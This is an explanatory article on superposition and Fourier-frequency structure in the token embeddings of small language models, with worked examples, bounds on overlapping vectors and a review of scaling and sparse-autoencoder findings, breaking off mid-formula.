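# Superposition and Fourier Frequencies in the Token Embeddings of Small Language Models

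## What are token embeddings and Fourier frequencies?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Neural networks work on numbers, so the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training.

Researchers who study these vectors have repeatedly found that models seem to represent more properties of their input than their vectors have dimensions, by letting properties share dimensions. This is called superposition. They have also found that when tokens have a natural order, as numbers and months do, their embeddings rise and fall along that order like sine waves, and a few frequencies often account for most of the variation. Whether the second finding is a case of the first depends on exactly what "superposition" and "Fourier frequencies"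 mean.

### From token to vector and back

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the embeddings form one big table, the embedding matrix. It has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, lay it out. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. If "thanks" is number 5 in the vocabulary, then the model fetches row 5 whenever "thanks" turns up, whatever the rest of the sentence. (GPT-2 also adds a second vector for the token's position in the text.)

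A token's row in the embedding table is the starting value of a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, while the layers between them, small feedforward networks called MLPs, work on one token at a time. So at any depth, the running vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Papers often call this running vector an "embedding" too, but strictly speaking, a token embedding is only the row from the table.

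A second matrix, the unembedding, turns the model's final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the final vector and the unembedding's vector for that token, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Many models, including GPT-2, reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding, a practice called weight tying. The small arithmetic networks trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

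With tying, the geometry of the table affects both the model's input and its output. A transformer with no layers can only guess the next token from the current one, and its score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of two vectors. If both vectors come from the same table, "Barack" after "Obama" gets the same score, even though it is less likely in English. A tied model therefore needs its layers to give the two orders different scores.

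### Features, directions and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a word being plural or a number being even. This definition is loose, and researchers haven't made it much more precise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular and say they aren't very attached to it.

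Their account of how a vector can hold several features at once is more precise. In a linear representation, each feature has its own direction W in the vector space. If two features are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A later layer can read off the first feature by taking the dot product with W₁. When W₁ has length 1, the result is

W₁ · (x₁W₁ + x₂W₂) = x₁ + x₂ (W₁ · W₂)

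The first term is the right answer and the second is an error. The size of the error depends on W₁ · W₂, the overlap of the two directions. For vectors of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two features at right angles therefore add no error to each other's readings. At 60 degrees the overlap is 0.5, so a second feature at full strength adds an error of 0.5 to the reading of the first.

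That false contribution is interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) applies the word to any pair of directions whose dot product isn't zero, but it helps to distinguish the overlap, which is always present, from the error, which arises only when the other feature is active. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, so if a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

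The dot product of two token embeddings also measures their similarity, though people often divide by the vectors' lengths first because longer vectors get larger dot products. If we ignore a normalisation step, we could rotate the whole vector space of a transformer, rotate every matrix that acts on it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. This would change the individual entries of every embedding but leave the dot products the same. So a single column of the embedding table means little by itself, and a good measurement of the embeddings should give the same result after a rotation.

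### Waves along a list of tokens

For N tokens in order, such as the numbers from 0 to N − 1, each column of their part of the table contains N values, which form a curve when plotted. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such curve as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the list. The number of cycles, k, is the wave's Fourier frequency. The wave repeats every N/k tokens, which is its period.

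To find how much of wave k a column contains, multiply the column by a cosine wave with k cycles and add up the products. Do the same with a sine wave, since the column may be out of step with the cosine. Then square the two totals and add them. A column that rises and falls along with the wave gives a large total, and otherwise the positive and negative products tend to cancel. Repeating this for every column j and adding up gives the power at frequency k:

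P(k) = (1/N) Σⱼ [ (Σₙ eⱼ(n) cos(2πkn/N))² + (Σₙ eⱼ(n) sin(2πkn/N))² ]

Here eⱼ(n) is entry j of the embedding of token n. This is the definition from *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), rewritten without complex numbers. Because it sums over all columns, rotating the embedding space does not change its value. Nanda and colleagues transformed their embedding matrix along the same axis for the numbers 0 to 112, and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) does the same for 521 numbers in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2.

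The full set of values P(k) is the power spectrum. At k = 0 the wave is flat, so P(0) reflects only the average embedding. The frequencies k and N − k always have equal power, because waves with k and N − k cycles have the same values, up to a sign, at whole numbers. This is why Nanda and colleagues plot 56 frequencies for their 113 numbers. Units also differ between papers. Fu and colleagues count cycles per token, so in their list of 1,000 numbers a wave of period 10 has frequency 1/10, rather than the 100 cycles it completes over the whole list.

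### Twelve tokens on a circle

In this example, twelve tokens sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, like the hours on a clock. Token n is at an angle of 30n degrees, and its embedding has two entries, cos 30n° and sin 30n°. The last two columns below give the tokens' coordinates on a second circle, half the size, which they go around twice.

| Token n | cos 30n° | sin 30n° | ½ cos 60n° | ½ sin 60n° |
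|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.43 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| 11 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.43 |

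For the first circle alone, the test wave at frequency 1 is a one-cycle cosine, which is the same as the cosine column. Multiplying the two squares each entry, and the squares add up to 6. Multiplying the cosine column by a one-cycle sine wave gives products that add up to 0. The sine column gives 0 with the cosine wave and 6 with the sine wave, so P(1) = (36 + 36)/12 = 6.

At frequency 2, the wave has the same value at tokens n and n + 6, but each column's value at n + 6 is the negative of its value at n. The products therefore cancel in pairs, and P(2) = 0. The sums at frequencies 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are also zero. All the power lies at frequency 1 and its mirror image, frequency 11, with 6 at each. The total power, 12, equals the sum of the squared lengths of the twelve embeddings, and this equality holds for any list of vectors.

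When each embedding has all four entries, P(1) is still 6, P(2) rises from 0 to 1.5, again with a mirror image, and everything else stays at zero. On the small circle alone, tokens 0 and 6 land on the same point, as do 1 and 7. But adding the small circle to the first increases the angle between neighbouring embeddings, and its cosine falls from 0.87 to 0.79.

Suppose instead that the model has only two dimensions available and adds the two circles together in the same plane, so that token n sits at (cos 30n° + ½ cos 60n°, sin 30n° + ½ sin 60n°). The power spectrum is still 6 at frequency 1 and 1.5 at frequency 2. A power spectrum shows which frequencies the embeddings contain and how strongly, but not whether those frequencies share dimensions.

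The spectrum also depends on the order of the list. Listing the same twelve points on the first circle in steps of five (0, 5, 10, 3, and so on) moves all the power to frequency 5, even though the embeddings stay the same.

Unlike Fourier analysis, principal component analysis ignores the order of the tokens and uses only their positions. It subtracts the average embedding, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A principal component plot shows each token as a dot, with two of these directions as axes. In the four-dimensional example, the large circle accounts for 12 of the 15 units of total power, or 80% of the spread, so components 1 and 2 show the clock face. Components 3 and 4 show the small circle, as six dots with two tokens on each. When both circles share a plane, there is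 only one plot, and it shows a lopsided loop.

Plots that mix frequencies have stranger shapes. If we plot cos 30n° against ½ cos 60n°, the points fall on a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Replacing cos 60n° with sin 60n° gives a figure of eight. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows such shapes, known as Lissajous curves, in plots of the embeddings of historical years. The first three components together give a circle that bends up and down twice, like the rim of a saddle.

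Month embeddings from real text come fairly close to the example. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) derived them from counts of which words appear near each other in a 17-million-token Wikipedia sample. The first four principal components split into two planes. The median angle between successive months is 31 degrees in one plane and 66 in the other, while perfect circles would give 30 and 60. The average cosine between the measured and ideal positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after the researchers shuffled the month labels.

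### Words with two meanings

"Frequency" can mean the number of cycles of a wave or the number of times a token occurs in a text. Fu and colleagues use both senses when they compute the Fourier spectrum of the numbers' "token frequency distribution", which is how often each number occurs in the training text. This spectrum has peaks of its own. "Token count" is a less ambiguous name for the second sense.

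"Superposition" in physics means adding waves together, but in the study of neural networks it means packing more features into a space than it has dimensions. The four-dimensional embeddings above are superpositions only in the first sense, because the four waves they add together lie along four perpendicular directions. In the two-dimensional version, four waves share two dimensions, so both senses apply if each wave counts as a feature. "Interference" also has two meanings. It can mean the reading error between overlapping features, but when Nanda and colleagues write that cosine waves "constructively interfere" at the correct answer, they mean that the waves add up to a high score there, which is helpful.

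### Three kinds of small model

Much of the evidence on superposition comes from toy autoencoders, tiny networks that compress a list of made-up feature values into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild the list. Elhage and colleagues use one with five features and two dimensions. These networks involve no text, but they are useful because the experimenters chose the features and so know exactly what the vectors should contain.

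The cleanest Fourier results come from transformers trained only on arithmetic. The main network of Nanda and colleagues has a single layer and adds two numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Its 128 dimensions are enough to place the embeddings of all 113 number tokens at right angles to one another, so the waves in its embedding table don't come simply from a shortage of dimensions.

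Small models trained on ordinary text are the hardest to interpret and the closest to the systems people use. They range from GPT-2 small to the models of around 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that Fu and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Researchers also study word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from which words appear near each other. These models are simple enough that Karkada and colleagues can predict their embeddings with a formula. In a text model, the embedding table contains tens of thousands of tokens besides the numbers and months, and nobody has a list of the features it represents.

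## How can a model represent more features than it has dimensions?

Elhage and colleagues built toy autoencoders to test whether networks pack features into shared dimensions, as other researchers had already suspected. Much of the later theoretical work analyzes the same autoencoders or similar ones.

### A network that squeezes a list and rebuilds it

The input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity mimics ordinary text, in which any particular feature, such as a mention of one celebrity, is usually absent. The network then does three things:

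1. It multiplies x by a matrix W with n columns but only m rows, where m is smaller than n. The result, h = Wx, has m numbers. Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, so h is a linear representation of the active features.
2. It takes the dot product of h with every column of W, which gives one reading per feature. For the whole list, this is WᵀWx.
3. It adds a bias bᵢ to each reading and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

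The rebuilt list is therefore

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², over many random inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature with importance 2 costs twice as much as the same error on a feature with importance 1.

In one experiment there were 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other 15, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were always active. As they became sparser, it stored extra features at other angles, beginning with the less important ones, until even the most important features were no longer at right angles to the rest. In an experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features and two dimensions, the two most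 important features each had their own axis at 0% sparsity, and the other three were not represented. At 80% the top four formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% all five formed a pentagon.

The ReLU matters because it can remove interference between features. At high sparsity, nearly every non-empty input has only one active feature, which causes false readings for all the features it overlaps with. If the overlap is negative, the false reading is below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive false readings too. A linear network can do neither, and Elhage and colleagues conclude that it never benefits from storing more features than dimensions.

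The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work it out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, for features that are either on or off. One feature points in the positive direction and the other in the negative, so h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) gives the second, and both are right unless the two features are on together and cancel out. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, this decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p falls toward 0. The best linear decoder explains 50% for any p.

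### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how features share space when there are many of them, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured each feature's share of a dimension, which they call its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator is large if the network represents the feature strongly. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including feature i itself, extends along Ŵᵢ. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1, and each feature in an opposed pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that the shares can never add up to more than m.

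The measured values clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted). Opposed pairs were common over a wide range of sparsity. The larger space had split into small subspaces at right angles to each other, each holding one of these shapes, so features in different subspaces don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere.

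It's doubtful how much of this tidiness carries over to real models. Elhage and colleagues thought it seemed "too elegant to be true" and probably depended partly on their particular toy model. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, with a different loss, that favours one large block over many small polygons. Unequal features also distort the shapes. If one feature of a pentagon becomes more frequent, the other four move away from it, and if it becomes rare enough, the network drops it and arranges the other four as two pairs of opposites. Features that tend to occur together can also overlap in a way that helps a linear decoder, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls linear superposition.

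### The pentagon, worked through

Five vectors of length 1 can be spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. A single Fourier frequency gives five tokens, in order, these same positions. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and vectors two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809.

Now choose a common length and bias so that a single feature at full strength comes back perfectly. If the squared length is s, the active feature reads s + b, which should be 1. Its neighbours read 0.309s + b, which should be 0. Solving the two equations gives s = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The two remaining features read −0.809 × 1.447 − 0.447 = −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0. Five features have passed through two numbers without any error. (The length is therefore √(1 − b), not 1/(1 − b) as Elhage and colleagues print it.)

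With more features active, the same weights do less well:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.276 | 1.894 | 0.276 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the model identifies them correctly but reconstructs them too strongly. When two features that aren't neighbours are active, both are reconstructed as zero and the inactive feature between them reads 0.447, because the sum of vectors 1 and 3 points exactly along vector 2. When all five are active, the vectors cancel and the result looks like an input with no active features.

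The pentagon is worth using only if these collisions are infrequent. Suppose each feature is on with probability p and otherwise off. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and guess the average for the other three, so its expected squared error is 3p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the pentagon's error is 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the alternative, because two or more features are on in only about 2% of inputs. At p = 0.5, two or more are on in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon's error is 1.5, compared with 0.75 for the alternative. The two errors are equal at about p = 0.25.

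Even when only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly only at full strength. At half strength, the recovered value is 0.276 instead of 0.5, because the bias that removes false readings also shrinks true ones. A network trained on strengths between 0 and 1 has to compromise between removing false readings and preserving true ones.

### Room for many nearly perpendicular vectors

Five features are crowded in a plane. A high-dimensional space has much more room for features, as long as the angles between their directions only have to be close to 90 degrees.

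Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof using random vectors. Each vector has m entries, each set to 1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip, so its length is 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of m terms, each randomly 1/m or −1/m. These terms mostly cancel, so the dot product is typically around 1/√m in absolute value. The probability that its absolute value exceeds a limit μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). Since n vectors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is below n² exp(−mμ²/2).

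For GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, with μ = 0.25, this comes to less than 10%. Someone who picked all the token vectors by flipping coins would therefore have a better than 90% chance that no two overlapped by more than 0.25. Because the number of dimensions is in the exponent, doubling it to 1,536 would give the same guarantee for more than eight billion vectors.

There is also a limit to how small the overlaps can be. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the Welch bound states that

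mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

where the mean runs over all pairs of different vectors. The proof takes a few lines. Put all the dot products in an n-by-n table, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them can be nonzero, since the vectors have only m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal, at n/m each, which makes it n²/m. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the bound.

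Vectors meet the bound if and only if they form a tight frame, a set that covers every direction of the space equally. The pentagon's vectors form a tight frame, and their mean squared overlap is (0.309² + 0.809²)/2 = 0.375, which equals the bound of 3/(2 × 4).

For GPT-2 small's table, the bound is 0.00128, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.036. Random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/768, or 0.00130, so they nearly reach the bound without any training. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, warn against treating closeness to the bound as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement. They measured the mean squared interference left by the best linear readout, and random vectors came within 0.05% of the bound. They also examined 40 published matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split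 a model's internal vectors into a long list of features. All 40 were further from the bound than random matrices of the same shape, by up to 20%. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model with random weights stayed within 0.7%, so the excess seems to come from what the real models had learned.

### How wide does the model have to be?

The polygons come from networks where only a few features share each block of dimensions. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same toy model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, more features joined the first group, until at a critical width it included all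 10,000.

The network was in superposition on both sides of this transition, since it always represented more features than it had dimensions. What changed was whether it left any out. Dropping a feature costs the same amount at any width. Keeping it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. With k features active on average, the two costs become comparable at a width of roughly

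m ~ k log(n/k)

For k = 50 active features out of n = 10,000, the critical width is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor that depends on how much the features' strengths vary. Below the critical width, the loss is approximately proportional to k, and extra dimensions help only a little. Well above it, the loss is proportional to k² log(n/k)/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss.

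If some features are more frequent than others, the model represents the frequent ones first and gives them more of the space. The critical width is then larger, because the rarest features are represented last. Guo and colleagues note that earlier work found the same inverse relation between loss and width in open language models. Their own theory assumes that features occur mostly independently and that interference behaves like Gaussian noise, and neither assumption is obviously true of text.

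### Reading the features back

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that a vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that each weight can be recovered by taking the vector's dot product with a fixed vector. They ask how many dimensions are needed for the second claim to hold, within a small error ε, for every combination of k active features.

About k² log n dimensions are enough to read n features with dot products when k are active. If no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features of strength at most 1 can't add more than ε to any reading, and random vectors have overlaps that small once the number of dimensions is about k² log n/ε². Garg and colleagues also prove that the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as k², however the vectors are arranged. A slower decoder that searches for a sparse list of features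 consistent with the vector needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions, a classic result from compressed sensing. In the toy model, adding a bias and a ReLU to the dot product removes small errors but doesn't change how the required number of dimensions grows with k.

The k² comes from requiring the readout to work for every combination of active features, including the unusual ones where all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. For k active features, overlaps of size 1/√m add up to k/√m if their signs all agree, but only to about √(k/m) if their signs are random. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to show that if the feature vectors are random, about k log n dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work with high probability on any one set of active features.

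The gap between typical and worst cases also appears in the toy model's formula. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with well-spread vectors, the model can identify the active features when about m/log n of them are active at random, but only about √m can be active if it must never fail. One example has 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, with every pair overlapping by exactly 1/7 or −1/7. When three features are active, an inactive feature's reading is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 5/7, so a cut-off between those values always separates them. When four are active, both limits are 4/7, and the cut-off fails for some combinations. With the same vectors, the model still correctly identifies the particular set of six active features that the paper plots.

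Networks also have to compute new features from the stored ones. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) considers a layer in which each pair of features has a unit that should fire only when both are active. If the features have random directions and their total number, n, is much larger than the number ever active together, k, the layer's input needs between 2 and 16 times k log n dimensions. The factor of 2 requires well-chosen biases and allows rare inputs to cause many errors at once. The factor of 16 applies when the layer uses a standard bias and the average number of errors must approach zero.

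### Two kinds of packing in an embedding table

Applied to token embeddings, this theory can describe two different things, depending on what counts as a feature.

In the first, each token is a feature. The input x has a single 1, in the entry for the current token, and the columns of W are the embeddings. GPT-2 small has far more tokens than dimensions, so many of its token vectors must overlap. But only one token occupies each position in the text, so k = 1 at the embedding table, the easiest case in all of the results above. No other active token interferes, and taking dot products with the token vectors picks out the right token as long as no other token's vector gives a larger dot product.

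In the second case, the features are properties of tokens, and a token has several of them. The vector x lists the properties of one token, and Wx is that token's embedding. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite earlier work on the word "tie", whose vector is approximately a sum of several topic directions. The most important of these directions lie close to words for clothing and competition records. Since k is greater than 1, the properties of a single token can interfere with each other.

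A model can pack in more tokens than it has dimensions without doing the same for features, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an embedding table used sixteen on-or-off properties, each with a direction at right angles to the others. Their 65,536 combinations would be more than enough to give every GPT-2 token its own vector. Thousands of those vectors would overlap, but no two properties would share a dimension. In the arithmetic network of Nanda and colleagues, there are few enough number tokens that their vectors could all be at right angles in its 128 dimensions, yet each vector could still be a sum of features drawn from a set of more than 128.

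A large overlap also does not always mean interference. Garg and colleagues point out that interference depends on the overlap between one feature's vector and the vector used to read another feature, and the reading vectors can differ from the feature vectors. They construct an example by adding the same large vector to every feature's vector, which makes the directions nearly parallel. Reading vectors almost at right angles to the shared vector still recover every feature. A large component common to all the embeddings in a table can therefore raise every overlap without making any token harder to identify.

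## How much do token embeddings in language models overlap?

Researchers found words sharing directions in embedding tables before anyone looked for superposition in transformers. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) showed that the vector of a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its meanings would have if each were a separate word. In one test, they picked two unrelated words, replaced both with the same made-up word throughout the text and trained new embeddings. The made-up word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors, with more weight on the more common word.

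They used sparse coding to recover meanings from an ordinary table of word vectors. This method finds a list of directions such that every vector in the table is nearly a sum of a few of them. Their list had about 2,000 directions for vectors of 300 dimensions, with at most five directions used for each word. Many of the directions corresponded to recognisable topics. The features are properties of words, and there are more of them than dimensions, so this is superposition in the sense of the toy models. However, the vectors came from word embedding models, not from a transformer.

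### Frequent tokens, rare tokens and the width of the model

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat each token as a feature and ask how the overlap between token vectors affects a model's loss. They adapt the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues so that its features differ in frequency rather than importance. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and on average one feature is active per input.

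Liu and colleagues also found that they could control superposition without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Strong weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero. When they reversed it, so that each step pushed every vector towards length 1, the network kept all its features.

With ordinary weight decay, a network of width m represents roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the rest, a regime called weak superposition. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, Σ pᵢ over all i > m, where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most frequent feature. If pᵢ falls off as 1/i^α, with α above 1, this sum shrinks as 1/m^(α−1). For other frequency distributions, the loss follows a different curve.

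Under strong superposition, every feature has a vector, and the loss comes from interference between these vectors. When feature j is active, it adds about (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² to the squared error of feature i. For many well-spread vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is close to the Welch bound of about 1/m, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m regardless of how often each feature occurs.

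Experiments with 10,240 features and widths (m) from 8 to 1,024 supported this. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to 1/m^a for three frequency curves. Under strong superposition, a was 1.01 when the frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss.

The rule breaks down when a few features are far more common than the rest. When feature frequencies followed a power law with exponent α above 1.5, the fitted exponent rose to roughly 2(α − 1). The number of vectors also matters, because only about m²/2 vectors in m dimensions can all keep their overlaps near 1/√m. Any others end up in a small region where they overlap heavily. Neither limit should matter much for GPT-2 small. Liu and colleagues found that token counts in four text collections follow a power law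 with α close to 1, and the model's 768 dimensions allow about 295,000 vectors with overlaps near 1/√m, several times its vocabulary.

### The same law in GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, ranging in size from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. They measured overlaps between the rows of the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so these rows are also its token embeddings. Pythia uses separate matrices, so its result applies only to the unembedding.

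Every token in every model had a vector of substantial length, and there are far more tokens than dimensions, so the researchers concluded that the models are in strong superposition. This result was almost inevitable, because a token with a zero-length vector would always get a score of 0 and the model could never give it a lower one. As Liu and colleagues themselves suggest, the model needs a vector it can point away from to make a token improbable.

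With each row of the embedding matrix scaled to length 1, the mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The data were too noisy to fit a line to. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, so a mean of exactly 1/m would make its typical overlap 0.025.

But random vectors follow the same law, so the law doesn't show that training arranged the token vectors carefully. In the toy model, the overlaps of the most strongly represented features usually varied less in size than those of random vectors, so training had spread them more evenly. The language-model data don't include this comparison.

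Liu and colleagues scaled the rows but did not subtract their average, so a component shared by all the rows would also inflate the measurement. If every row in a 768-dimensional table had length 1 and a component of 0.5 along one common direction, but was otherwise random, the mean squared overlap would be nearly 50 times the 1/768 expected for fully random rows.

The evidence from the loss is more informative. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted

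L = C/m^a + L₀

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant L₀ for each pairing of model family and text collection. The constant allows for the part of the loss that no increase in width removes, such as the real uncertainty about what comes next in a sentence. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they derived 0.88 ± 0.06.

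Under weak superposition with α = 1, a network of width m would ignore a share ln(n/m)/ln n of token occurrences. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that share is 39% at width 768 and 32% at width 1,536, so doubling the width would reduce this part of the loss by only a sixth. The fitted exponent of 0.91 implies a reduction of almost half.

Wider models in these families are also deeper, and the number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.5, where m is the width. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss due to the layers and the loss due to overlapping token vectors shrink at similar rates, but they did not measure the two separately. The law for the loss fits strong superposition well, but it does not show that the overlap causes it.

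### What sparse autoencoders find in random networks

The overlaps between token vectors don't show which properties of a token its vector encodes. To find these properties, most researchers now use sparse autoencoders, a neural-network version of sparse coding. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector h from the model and computes a long list of numbers, called latents. It sets all but the largest few latents to zero, then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one for each remaining latent. Training minimises the difference between h and the rebuilt vector. If the model stores many features in few dimensions, with only a few active at once, each latent should come to represent one feature.

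A good reconstruction doesn't prove that this has happened. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the obvious check of applying the tool to networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

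- In one version, Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaced the values in every weight matrix, including the embeddings.
- Another had the same noise everywhere except in the embedding and unembedding matrices, which kept their trained values.
- A third was the original model before its first training step.
- The control kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

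They used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to score the latents. It read passages in which a latent was active and wrote a description of what the latent responds to. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to judge from the description alone whether the right tokens were marked.

In many settings, latents from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and reconstruction quality was often similar. Only the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which the scores effectively distinguished trained networks from random ones.

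The control, which removes the fixed link between token and vector, suggests why random networks do so well. Even if the embedding of "cat" is random, it is the same vector every time "cat" occurs, so a latent can learn to detect it, and "responds to the word cat" is then a correct description. Heap and colleagues also found that latents in the randomised networks tended to respond to one token or a handful. In the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

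A sparse autoencoder can therefore produce clear, well-described latents from a table of random token vectors. These experiments used 64 latents per dimension, which gives 49,152 for Pythia-160M, nearly one for every token in its vocabulary. Arora, Li and colleagues had less freedom in 2018 because many more words had to share their 2,000 directions. Their test with made-up words did not depend on sparse coding.

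### Which overlaps do harm

Overlap matters only if it makes a model's predictions worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this effect for individual pairs of tokens. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

Because the current token's embedding stays in the residual stream, part of every prediction bypasses the layer. If eᵢ is the embedding of token i and uⱼ is the unembedding's vector for token j, this direct path adds

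wᵢⱼ = eᵢ · uⱼ

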